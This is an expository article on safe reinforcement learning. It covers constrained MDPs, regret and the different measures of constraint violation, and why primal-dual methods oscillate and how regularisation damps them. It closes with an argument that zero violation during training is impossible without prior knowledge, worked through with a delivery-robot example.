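# Zero Constraint Violation During Reinforcement Learning: What Can Be Guaranteed When the Dynamics Are Unknown

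## Background: constraints, policies and learning by trial

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and picks an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the surroundings move to a new state. Nobody tells the agent the right action in advance, so it has to try actions, some of which will have results that nobody could predict. A bad trial can do harm if it involves a real robot, a power grid or a patient, whereas in a simulator it only wastes a little computing time. Researchers therefore assign each step a cost as well as a reward, and limit the total cost the agent may accumulate.

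Many algorithms for this problem end with a policy that stays within the limit. It is much harder to stay within the limit during training as well, while the agent is still learning how its environment behaves. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 18 algorithms that learn by live interaction under the most common type of constraint, and only one of them has a guarantee of safety during training.

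### The decision problem

Suppose a delivery robot works in a small building with 20 locations, which are the states. In each location it has 4 actions, one per direction. Its wheels sometimes slip, so the same action can lead to different next locations. The probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$ is $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and these transition probabilities make up the dynamics. A delivery run lasts 10 steps, after which the robot returns to its dock and starts again. Each run is an episode, and its length is the horizon, $H = 10$. Each step on a wet floor has a cost of 1, and each dry step has a cost of 0.

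A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns, for every state and step, a probability to each action. Every policy has an expected total reward and an expected total cost per episode:

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\right], \qquad V_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\right].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over slipping wheels and over the policy's own random choices. The task is then to

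$$\text{maximise } V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the cost limit. For the robot $\tau = 2$: on average, at most two of the ten steps may be on wet floor. This is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

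If the robot's designers knew the transition probabilities, rewards and costs, the problem would be routine. Let $q_h(s,a)$ be the probability that, under some policy, the robot is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. The expected cost is the sum of $q_h(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all states, actions and steps, and the expected reward has the same form. Both are linear in $q$, so linear programming finds the best policy. The robot's linear program has $20 \times 4 \times 10 = 800$ unknowns.

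The best policy within the limit may have to be random, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose the robot has only two sensible routes. On average, the cautious route earns a reward of 3 at a cost of 1, and the fast route earns 9 at a cost of 4, which breaks the limit of 2. A robot that takes the fast route on a random third of its runs, and the cautious route otherwise, has an expected cost of $1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 = 2$, which meets the limit. Its expected reward is $3 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 6 = 5$, more than the cautious route alone earns. This policy counts as safe even though a third of its runs have an average cost of 4.

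### What the agent lacks at the start

In reinforcement learning, the transition probabilities are unknown. The robot's problem has $20 \times 4 \times 20 = 1{,}600$ of them, or 16,000 if they can differ from step to step. In a typical setup, used in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), the agent knows the states, actions, episode length and limits, but not the transition probabilities or expected costs. It observes costs only for the steps it takes. Some work assumes the agent knows more. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) gives the agent the reward and cost functions, leaving only the transitions to learn. For the robot, that would mean having a map of the wet patches. It still could not compute the expected cost of a route, because it would not know how often its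 wheels will slide it into a puddle.

Ignorance costs reward, and the standard measure of the loss is regret. If the agent runs policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$ over $K$ episodes, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy within the limit, then

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_r(\pi^*) - V_r(\pi_k)\big).$$

A robot that always drives the cautious route has a regret of $5 - 3 = 2$ per episode, or 2,000 after a thousand episodes. One that always drives the fast route has a regret of $5 - 9 = -4$ per episode. It beats the benchmark by violating the constraint that the benchmark must satisfy, so low regret alone is not evidence of safety. Theorists look for regret that grows more slowly than $K$, and they often prove a bound of order $\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithmic factors. A hundred times as many episodes then produce only about ten times the regret, and the average regret per episode shrinks towards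 zero.

To learn the dynamics, the agent counts. Each time the robot tries to go north from location 7, it records where it ended up, and the share of tries that ended in location 8 is its estimate of that probability. An estimate from few tries can be far off, so each one needs an error bar. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, use a common radius for transition probabilities, rewards and costs. After $N$ visits to a state and action at a given step of the episode it is

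$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{Z}{\max(N,1)}}, \qquad Z = \ln\frac{16\,S^2 A H K}{\delta},$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions and an accepted failure probability $\delta$. The logarithm is the price of having all the error bars hold at once, over the whole of training. For the robot, with 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, $Z$ is about 24.7. After 25 visits the radius is 0.99, which rules out almost nothing for a quantity between 0 and 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 2,500 visits.

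The models that fit inside all the error bars form the confidence set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true model throughout learning. One of the algorithms of Efroni and colleagues plans with the most favourable model in the set, which makes the agent explore but can lead it to exceed the real limit. Planning with the least favourable model instead gives a pessimistic cost estimate. A policy that stays within the limit under that model does so under every model in the set, and therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, under the true model.

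Counting does not work when states are continuous, since a robot arm never returns to exactly the same position. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead build the confidence set from a learned model. The set contains all dynamics within a multiple of the model's uncertainty around its prediction. They must assume that the true dynamics are smooth, with known constants. They also point out that the set before the first episode formally describes the agent's prior knowledge. Without prior knowledge, this first set excludes no dynamics.

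### Four kinds of limit

The robot's limit is on expected cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay within its battery capacity until it reaches a charger. If the constraint is written as an expectation, it keeps average consumption below capacity, but the car may still run out of charge on some trips. Similarly, a robot policy that stays dry in four episodes out of five and spends the whole of the fifth on wet floor has an expected cost of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, which satisfies the limit.

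For systems that never reset, the natural quantity is the long-run average cost per step. Yu and colleagues give the example of a wireless transmitter that should use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay of its messages below a bound. Many algorithms instead use a discounted total, in which a cost $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, warn that replacing the average with this total steers the search towards policies that are safe only in the short term. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that has zero cost for 50 steps and a cost of 1 at every step after that has a discounted total of about 0.05 out of a possible 10, even though its long-run average is 1, the highest possible.

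A stepwise constraint must hold at every time step, so staying well under the limit at one step does not make up for exceeding it at another. Torque limits on a robot arm are the standard example, since exceeding them once can wreck the hardware, and Kushwaha and colleagues add the examples of grid voltage and drug doses. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe only if its expected cost is within the threshold and every state it could lead to also offers a safe action, through to the end of the episode. For example, if a robot must never touch wet floor, it cannot enter a dry corridor whose only exits are wet, unless the episode ends before it has to leave.

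The fourth kind is almost-sure avoidance, which requires that, with probability 1, the agent never enters a certain state. For example, a self-driving car must never collide. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) treats avoidance as the strictest case of a damage budget, where no single run may exceed $\Delta$ units of damage and $\Delta = 0$. If $\Delta$ is positive, the agent has to track its remaining budget as part of its state. In the paper's small example, going left earns reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. The best policy goes left exactly $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy that looks only at the current state cannot do this, because the state is the same each time and any fixed positive chance of going left leaves some chance of exceeding the budget.

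Some kinds of guarantee imply others, but not the reverse. Wachi and colleagues use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states, so keeping that expected number at or below 0.05 keeps the probability at or below 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this bound into a cost function. Over $T+1$ steps, each step in an unsafe state has a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$, and each step in a safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$. Without discounting, keeping the expected total cost at or below zero keeps the probability of any unsafe visit at or below $\delta$.

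Meeting a limit on the probability of a violation does not guarantee meeting the same limit on the expected count. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of landing on wet floor at the first step and, if it does, stays there for all ten steps. It meets the 5% limit on probability, but its expected count is 0.5, ten times the limit on the count. For costs that are never negative, limiting the expected cost to $\tau$ is equivalent to limiting the cost with certainty only when $\tau = 0$, where any chance of a wet step breaks the limit.

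### Room below the limit

A policy is strictly safe if its expected cost is below the limit, $V_c(\pi) < \tau$. Its slack is $\tau - V_c(\pi)$. The robot's designers have already tested the cautious route, which has an expected cost of 1. The limit is 2, so the route's slack is 1. A CMDP satisfies the Slater condition, a term from convex optimisation, if at least one policy has positive slack.

Nearly every guarantee in this field rests on an assumption of this kind, but the assumptions differ even though they share a name. For their two algorithms based on linear programming, Efroni and colleagues assume only that some policy meets the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, assume that a strictly safe policy exists. Yu and colleagues assume that the agent knows a positive amount of slack that some policy is certain to have, but not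 which policy has it. Liu and colleagues treat two cases. When the agent has a strictly safe policy and knows its cost, they prove zero violation. When it knows only the cost and that such a policy exists, they prove only that the total violation stays bounded, with safe episodes allowed to cancel unsafe ones.

It is useful for the robot to know that a route with cost 1 exists somewhere in the building, but that is not enough to choose its first move, whereas turn-by-turn directions would be.

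Some safe policies also have more slack than others. Zuo and Stradi distinguish the slack of the starting policy, $d$, from the largest slack that any policy can achieve, $\rho$. For the robot, $d = 1$. If the building also has a completely dry route that nobody has found yet, $\rho = 2$. Their agent is given $d$ but not $\rho$, and it needs only an upper bound on the cost of its starting policy that is below the limit, not the exact cost.

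### Can every policy run in training be safe?

A learner that knows the cautious route can trivially stay safe by driving it forever. Every episode then meets the limit, but the regret grows by 2 each time, so a useful answer has to include learning. Wendl and colleagues consider poor performance tolerable during learning, but not unsafe policies.

Two sorts of chance enter the requirement. The expectation in $V_c$ averages over luck within an episode, so a robot that fulfils it can still have a wet day. A separate probability, $\delta$, covers the risk that unlucky data mislead the agent about the dynamics, so that it runs a policy whose expected cost really is above the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that safety during learning typically takes extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe policy to start from. The question is which assumptions suffice, and it has an exact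 form. Can an agent that starts without the transition probabilities, and often without the costs, choose its policies so that

$$\Pr\big(V_c(\pi_k) \le \tau \ \text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,K\big) \ \ge\ 1-\delta,$$

while its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes?

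## Why a small total violation does not make training safe

Most guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning allow unsafe policies in some training episodes and bound only the total amount by which the agent exceeds the limit. How safe this makes training depends on whether safe episodes can offset unsafe ones in the total, and on how fast the total may grow.

### Four measures of violation

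Let $x_k = V_c(\pi_k) - \tau$ be the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$ minus the limit. If $x_k$ is positive, the policy is unsafe. If it is negative, the policy has slack. The net violation over $K$ episodes is the plain sum,

$$N(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k,$$

so an episode with slack cancels an unsafe one. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". The positive-part violation leaves the slack out:

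$$P(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} [x_k]_+, \qquad [x]_+ = \max(0,x).$$

Violation is bounded if the total stays below some constant however long training lasts. This can be required of $P(K)$ or only of $N(K)$, and Liu and colleagues bound only $N(K)$. Zero violation during learning instead requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no $x_k$ is positive.

Suppose the delivery robot alternates between two policies. One is the cautious route, with an expected cost of 1. The other takes the fast route on a random two thirds of its runs, and has an expected cost of $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 3 = 3$. The limit is 2. Over 10,000 episodes,

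$$N = 5{,}000\times(-1) + 5{,}000\times 1 = 0, \qquad P = 5{,}000 \times 1 = 5{,}000.$$

Half the episodes are unsafe, yet the net violation is zero. Regret is also zero, because the cautious route earns 3 and the other policy earns $3 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 6 = 7$, for an average of 5, which is what the best safe policy earns. Müller and colleagues' basic objection to net totals is that an agent can have zero regret and still be unsafe every second episode.

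If the cost is money, cancelling may be reasonable, because savings on one run can cover overspending on another. For physical harm it usually isn't. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by being overly safe on other trips. Zuo, Wang and He (2026) give two more examples in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Overloads in power grids build up as mechanical or thermal stress, and a few severe breaches in automated anaesthesia may do irreversible harm.

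Zero violation is the strongest of the four. It makes $P(K)$ zero and therefore bounded. Since $N(K)$ never exceeds $P(K)$, any upper bound on $P(K)$ also bounds $N(K)$ from above. None of these implications holds in reverse. For example, a robot that exceeds the limit by $1/k^2$ in episode $k$ has a positive-part violation below 1.65 however many episodes it runs, but every episode is unsafe.

A bounded net violation does not imply a slowly growing positive-part violation, or vice versa. The alternating robot's net violation never rises above 1, but its positive-part violation grows by 1 every two episodes. Suppose another robot exceeds the limit by 1 in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and is exactly at the limit in all others. After $K$ episodes, its net and positive-part violations are both about $\sqrt{K}$, which grows slowly but without bound.

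The terms in this literature can be misleading. Many papers call $P(K)$ "strong" violation. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) call it "hard constraint violation" and prove that it grows slowly. Zuo and Stradi use "hard constraints" for a much stricter requirement, that every episode meets the limit with high probability. Some results labeled "zero violation" still allow violations early in training.

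### What "sublinear" promises

A total is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, as the regret bounds in the previous section do. Suppose $P(K)$ is at most $\sqrt{K}$. Then the total violation is at most 100 after 10,000 episodes and at most 1,000 after a million. The bound on the average per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total violation allowed keeps growing.

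A total violation of 100 can come from very different training runs. An episode spent entirely on wet floor has a cost of 10, which is 8 above the limit, so the robot could spend 12 whole episodes there. It could also exceed the limit by 1 in each of 100 episodes, or by 0.01 in all 10,000. All the violations could fall in the last hundred episodes, after a long safe stretch had persuaded everyone that the robot was ready. The violations may also never stop, as with the robot that is unsafe in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, at longer and longer intervals.

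The factors in front of $\sqrt{K}$ also matter. Liu and colleagues give the worst-case order of the bound for Efroni and colleagues' linear programming algorithms as $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$. For the robot, this is about $17{,}900\sqrt{K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The robot cannot exceed its limit by more than 8 per episode, or $8K$ in total, so the bound rules nothing out until it drops below $8K$, after about 5 million episodes.

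### Why primal-dual methods oscillate

Efroni and colleagues proved that $P(K)$ is of order $\sqrt{K}$ for two algorithms that solve a linear program in every episode. They also analysed two algorithms that avoid the linear program, which takes a great deal of computation when there are many states, but they could bound only $N(K)$ for these. The weaker result matters most in practice, because these two algorithms are closely related to the methods people use with neural networks.

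The cheaper algorithms put a price on cost. The price is a number $\lambda \ge 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and the agent tries to maximise

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(V_c(\pi) - \tau\big).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with no constraint. After each episode the algorithm adjusts the price:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\, x_k\big),$$

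where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises after a violation and falls after an episode with slack. Methods that update both the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) are called primal-dual.

Suppose the robot knows its two routes perfectly. At a price of $\lambda$ the fast route is worth $9 - 4\lambda$ and the cautious route $3 - \lambda$, apart from a term that is the same for both. The fast route is better when $\lambda$ is below 2, and the cautious route is better when it is above 2. With $\eta = 0.6$ and a starting price of zero, training goes like this:

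| Episode | Multiplier | Value of fast route | Value of cautious route | Choice | Cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 | fast | +2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 | fast | +2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | cautious | −1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | fast | +2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | −3 | 0 | cautious | −1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 | cautious | −1 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | fast | +2 |

From episode 4 the pattern repeats every three episodes. The average cost over a cycle is $(4+1+1)/3 = 2$, and the average reward is $(9+3+3)/3 = 5$, which equals the optimum. After 10,000 episodes the net violation is 5, but the robot has run an unsafe policy 3,335 times and its positive-part violation is 6,670.

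As long as the multiplier does not return to zero, it equals $\eta$ times the net violation, which is the sum of all past violations and slacks. Here the multiplier ends at 3.0, which is $0.6 \times 5$. The net violation stays small because it must stay within a fixed range if the multiplier does, but nothing in this mechanism controls the positive part.

The best safe policy is a random mix of routes, but the algorithm never runs that mix. It runs the individual routes one after another, in the right proportions. Running one of the 10,000 past policies, picked at random, would give an expected cost of 2.0005, so the policies are practically safe on average, although the last one may not be.

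A smaller step doesn't stop the oscillation. With $\eta = 0.06$, the robot takes the fast route 17 times before the price passes 2, then falls into the same three-episode cycle. Better knowledge of the building wouldn't stop it either, since the robot already knew the cost and reward of both routes. Müller and colleagues note that even papers that assume full knowledge of the problem had mostly proved convergence only for averages of policies. Many primal-dual methods change the policy gradually, raising the probability of actions that look good at the current price, but this does not remove the oscillation.

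### Damping the oscillation

Efroni and colleagues suspected that the gap between their two sets of results came from the optimisation method rather than a flaw in their proofs. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could have a sublinear positive-part violation. In 2024 Müller and colleagues changed the method and gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual algorithm.

Their change is called regularisation. They add a small term to the objective,

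$$L_w(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + w\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big),$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's choices are and $w$ sets the strength. The policy maximises this objective, so it earns a bonus for mixing its actions. It no longer jumps from one route to the other when the price passes 2, and instead shifts its probabilities smoothly. The multiplier minimises the objective, so the squared term pulls it back towards zero:

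$$\lambda_{k+1} = (1-\eta w)\lambda_k + \eta\, x_k,$$

cut off at zero and at a maximum value. Together the two terms damp the oscillation, and with small enough steps the policy and the multiplier settle down.

The multiplier stops moving when $x_k = w\lambda_k$, so the final policy slightly exceeds the limit. If the robot chooses only between its two routes, the multiplier settles near 2, so with $w = 0.05$ the final policy exceeds the limit by about 0.1. A larger $w$ damps the oscillations better but leaves a larger permanent violation. Müller and colleagues therefore set $w$ to $K^{-1/7}$, which makes it smaller when training is longer.

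With this choice they prove last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policies themselves converge, not only their average. Both the positive-part violation and the positive-part regret, which counts only episodes that earn less than the best safe policy, are at most a constant times $K^{0.93}$, which is barely sublinear. Even if the constant were 1, the bound for 10,000 episodes would be about 5,250, more than the alternating robot's 5,000. Cutting the bound on average violation tenfold would take about $10^{14}$ times as many episodes, compared with a hundred times as many for a $\sqrt{K}$ bound.

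A bound on $P(K)$ does limit the number of clearly unsafe episodes. Each episode that exceeds the limit by at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the total, so if $P(K) \le K^{\alpha}$, there can be at most $K^{\alpha}/\varepsilon$ of them. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at most 1,000 of 10,000 episodes (10%), or 10,000 of a million (1%). With $\alpha = 0.93$, the bound for 10,000 episodes is about 52,000, which is more than the number of episodes and so restricts nothing. The fraction of clearly unsafe episodes still approaches zero as $K$ grows, which a bound on net violation cannot guarantee.

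Müller and colleagues also show how to turn "almost safe in most episodes" into "safe in most episodes". The agent plans against a limit stricter by $\varepsilon$, so an overshoot smaller than $\varepsilon$ does not cross the real limit. In the $\sqrt{K}$ case, tightening the limit by $K^{-1/4}$, or 0.1 for 10,000 episodes, again leaves up to 1,000 unsafe episodes. They state that their method does not make every episode safe.

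Their experiments used small random problems with 5 states, 5 actions, 5 steps and one constraint. They deliberately made reward and safety conflict, because in a purely random problem the constraint is usually easy to satisfy and nothing oscillates. They gave each algorithm six hyperparameter settings and averaged the best results over five runs. The unregularised method kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it, and changing the learning rate affected the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The regularised method's oscillations died down. The unregularised method still did better on net violation and net regret, so choosing by those totals alone would have meant picking the less safe algorithm.

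However, the plots use hand-tuned values because the settings the theorem prescribes need very many episodes to show a benefit. I would therefore not read these experiments as a test of the theorem.

The hand-tuned runs show that damping works on small problems, not that the guaranteed rate is realistic.

Stradi and colleagues reduced the exponent to the optimal 0.5, for both positive-part regret and positive-part violation, without regularisation. Their multiplier has only two values. It is zero if the current policy is within the limit under an optimistic estimate, and $(H+1)/\rho$ otherwise, where $\rho$ is again the largest slack that any policy can achieve. For the robot, $\rho = 2$ if the dry route exists, so the larger value is $11/2 = 5.5$. With that multiplier, the fast route scores $9 - 5.5\times 2 = -2$, below the 5 of the best safe policy. The larger value is high enough that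 no unsafe policy can outscore the best safe one, so no episode can build up a surplus that offsets a violation in another. Because the multiplier jumps between its two values, they pair it with a policy update designed for rewards that change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm needs $\rho$ as an input, and an agent that has never seen the building may not know it.

Zuo and colleagues go further with an algorithm called FlexDOME, whose positive-part violation stays constant apart from logarithmic factors. FlexDOME combines regularisation with a safety margin, an amount by which it tightens the limit. In earlier work with margins, the sum of all margins offset the sum of all errors, which bounds net violation but not $P(K)$. FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in each late episode separately. The errors shrink at least as fast as $k^{-1/6}$, up to logarithms, so the margin shrinks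 at that rate too, and the late violations add up to almost nothing. The trade-off is a regret of order $K^{5/6}$.

The constant can be very large. In early episodes the margin may be so large that no policy satisfies the tightened limit, and the proof assumes the worst possible violation in each of those episodes. This phase lasts on the order of $(H^3 C)^3$ episodes, where $C$ depends on the size of the problem. For the robot, with $H = 10$ and $C$ set to 1, that is a billion episodes. In experiments on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, the authors multiplied the margin by $10^{-5}$ to make it less conservative. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero in every episode, while two competing methods oscillated. Without the regularisation, FlexDOME oscillated too.

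Yu and colleagues extend the $\sqrt{K}$ rate to problems with very many states, if transitions, rewards and costs are linear in a known set of features. Their method does not require a strictly safe policy to exist. It also works when rewards and costs change arbitrarily between episodes, as long as the agent sees the full reward and cost functions after each episode.

| Method | Bound on positive-part violation | Extra episodes needed to cut the average bound tenfold | What it assumes about slack |
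|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | $\sqrt{K}$ | 100 times | some policy meets the limit |
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | about $10^{14}$ times | a strictly safe policy exists, and its slack sets the multiplier's range |
| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{K}$ | 100 times | the agent knows the largest slack |
| Zuo and colleagues, FlexDOME | constant, up to logarithms | about 10 times | a strictly safe policy exists, and its slack sets the multiplier's range |
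| Yu and colleagues | $\sqrt{K}$ | 100 times | some policy meets the limit |

Other work aims only at the final policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue that the last policy is the one that should be safe, because people deploy a single policy and not an average of all the policies the agent tried. They reduce the number of episodes needed for a final error of $\varepsilon$ from order $\varepsilon^{-14}$, which they derive from the analysis of Müller and colleagues, to order $\varepsilon^{-6}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring the other factors, that is a million episodes instead of $10^{14}$. This is valuable when training happens in a simulator, but on a real robot the guarantee does not cover the million episodes before the last one.

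### Violations while deep methods train

The theorems no longer apply when these methods use neural networks, but the multiplier still oscillates. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard multiplier as an integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error. It responds late when the policy changes quickly, then overshoots. The paper's alternative estimates the disturbance and corrects for it directly. On tasks from the OmniSafe benchmark suite, it reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% and their size by up to 89%. These figures are best cases relative to other methods, so we can't infer from them how many violations remained.

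Their method also allows early violations by design. It guides the cost along a target that starts at the untrained policy's cost and falls smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at 100 and is not yet changing, and the limit is 25, the target is still about 80 after one unit of the schedule's time scale and 28 after five. The gradual descent avoids large swings later, but the agent exceeds the limit throughout it.

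Researchers mostly compare deep methods on simulated robots. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym, an influential set of navigation tasks with separate reward and cost signals. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a recent successor that runs on graphics processors and is up to 200 times faster than comparable older benchmarks. Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe learning methods on eight tasks for 500 million steps each, usually with ten random seeds, and none was best across all tasks. In their main comparison, they call a method safe if its final policy has an average cost below 25 over 128 test episodes. A method can pass this test after any number of violations in training, and they report those violations in an appendix.

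Benchmarks that count violations during training can still miss many of them. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes another Lagrangian method, measures the share of training epochs whose average cost is above the limit, but only after the first 30% of training. An agent that was unsafe throughout that first 30% and safe afterwards would get a perfect score of zero. Averaging within an epoch also lets safe episodes cancel out unsafe ones. If each epoch contained an even number of the alternating robot's episodes, every epoch would have an average cost of exactly 2, and none would count as a violation.

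A policy's expected cost is also hard to measure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that experiments can only estimate it from a finite number of test runs. Suppose a robot policy has a 75% chance of staying dry in each run and otherwise spends the whole run on wet floor. Its expected cost is 2.5, which breaks the limit of 2. If it is tested five times, there is a 24% chance that it stays dry every time and its estimated cost is zero.

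## Why zero violation is impossible with no prior knowledge

An agent that must never run an unsafe policy has to start with a safe one. If it knows nothing about its environment, it can only guess which policies are safe, and later learning can't undo the violation if its first guess is wrong.

### Two buildings

Suppose the delivery robot has to leave its dock through one of two doors, A or B. It has no map, and it could be in either of two buildings whose docks look the same. In the first building, everything behind door A is wet, so a run through A has a cost of 10, and everything behind door B is dry. In the second, it is the other way round. The limit is still 2.

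Before the first run, the robot has seen nothing that differs between the buildings, so it must choose its first policy the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy takes door A. Its expected cost is $10p$ in the first building and $10(1-p)$ in the second. To meet the limit in both, $p$ would have to be at most 0.2 and at least 0.8, so every policy exceeds the limit in at least one building.

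The robot could also draw its first policy at random, for example by tossing a coin and committing to a door. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the probabilities that the policy it draws is unsafe in the first and second building. Every policy is unsafe somewhere, so

$$u_1 + u_2 \ge 1, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \max(u_1, u_2) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In at least one building, the first episode violates the constraint with probability at least one half, so no algorithm can guarantee zero violation in both buildings with a failure probability $\delta$ below 0.5.

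Both buildings have a completely dry route, so knowing that a strictly safe policy exists, or even knowing its constraint cost, does not help the robot choose. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) describes a version with rewards, called the "Heaven or Hell problem". One action has an unbounded positive reward and the other an unbounded negative one, and the agent can do no better than guess.

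The odds can get worse with more doors. Suppose only one of $n$ doors is dry, which gives $n$ possible buildings. A policy is safe in a given building only if it takes the dry door with probability at least 0.8. It can do that for only one door, so each policy is safe in at most one building. The probabilities that the first policy is safe therefore sum to at most 1 over the $n$ buildings, so in some building the probability is at most $1/n$. In that building, the first policy is unsafe with probability at least 75% if there are four doors and at least 95% if there are 20.

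If only one of $n \ge 5$ doors is wet, the robot can meet the limit of 2 in every building by choosing a door uniformly at random, because the expected cost is $10/n \le 2$. Under a limit of zero, the same policy would be unsafe in every building.

### Actions that look harmless

The argument also works if the agent knows every cost and lacks only the transition probabilities. Suppose the robot has a full map of the wet patches, and both doors open onto dry corridors. One corridor slopes down into a flooded basement with no way out, but the robot doesn't know which. The first step has zero cost through either door, but in the wrong corridor the other nine steps are wet, for a total cost of 9. A policy that is safe in both buildings would need $9p \le 2$ and $9(1-p) \le 2$, which is again impossible.

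The robot makes its mistake in a dry place, with an action that violates no constraint. An agent needs to know something about the dynamics to recognise a state with no safe exit before entering it.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the robot knows no safe action, gets no warning before it chooses, and cannot infer anything from similarities between actions. A humidity sensor in the dock would make the second assumption false. The third would be false if, say, the doors were so close together that one could not be much wetter than the other, which would rule out both buildings in the example.

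Breaking the first assumption may not be enough. Suppose the robot can stay in its dock, which is dry but earns no reward, and the limit is now zero. The robot is safe if it stays, but its regret keeps growing and it learns nothing about what lies behind the doors. If it leaves, it may break the limit.

Liaw and Plaut prove a result of this kind. In each of $T$ rounds, their agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a risky action. Each commitment earns 1 in one world and $1 - LT$ in the other, where $L$ limits how fast rewards can change as situations become less familiar. An agent that never commits has a regret of $T$ in the first world, and an agent that commits even once has a regret of at least $LT - 1$ in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average regret for any agent is at least the smaller of $T/2$ and $(LT-1)/2$, so it grows at least in proportion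 to $T$.

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret and satisfy the constraints in every round, even if the guarantee only has to hold with high probability. This is true even for multi-armed bandits, which have a single state. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) includes a similar impossibility theorem. In one of its examples where learning succeeds, any two candidate constraint functions differ by at least a minimum amount on some action in an initial set. If those actions are safe, the agent can identify the true function using only them.

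The two-building argument does not show that a violation will happen, since the robot may guess right. It also does not show that violations must go on forever. After one run through the wet door, the robot can identify which building it is in and use the dry door from then on, so its positive-part violation is at most 8, however long it trains.

### How researchers describe the limit

Müller and colleagues attribute the unsafe episodes their algorithm still produces to the CMDP model rather than to their method. They argue that when costs and transitions are unknown, an agent has to try an action at least once to find out that it is unsafe. This is true in the two buildings but not in general, because further assumptions, which they allow for, can make the trial unnecessary.

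Liu and colleagues write more cautiously that without a known strictly safe policy they "may not be able to guarantee" zero violation. They don't prove that it is impossible, but the example of the two buildings does so for their second setting, in which the agent knows the cost of a safe policy but not the policy itself.

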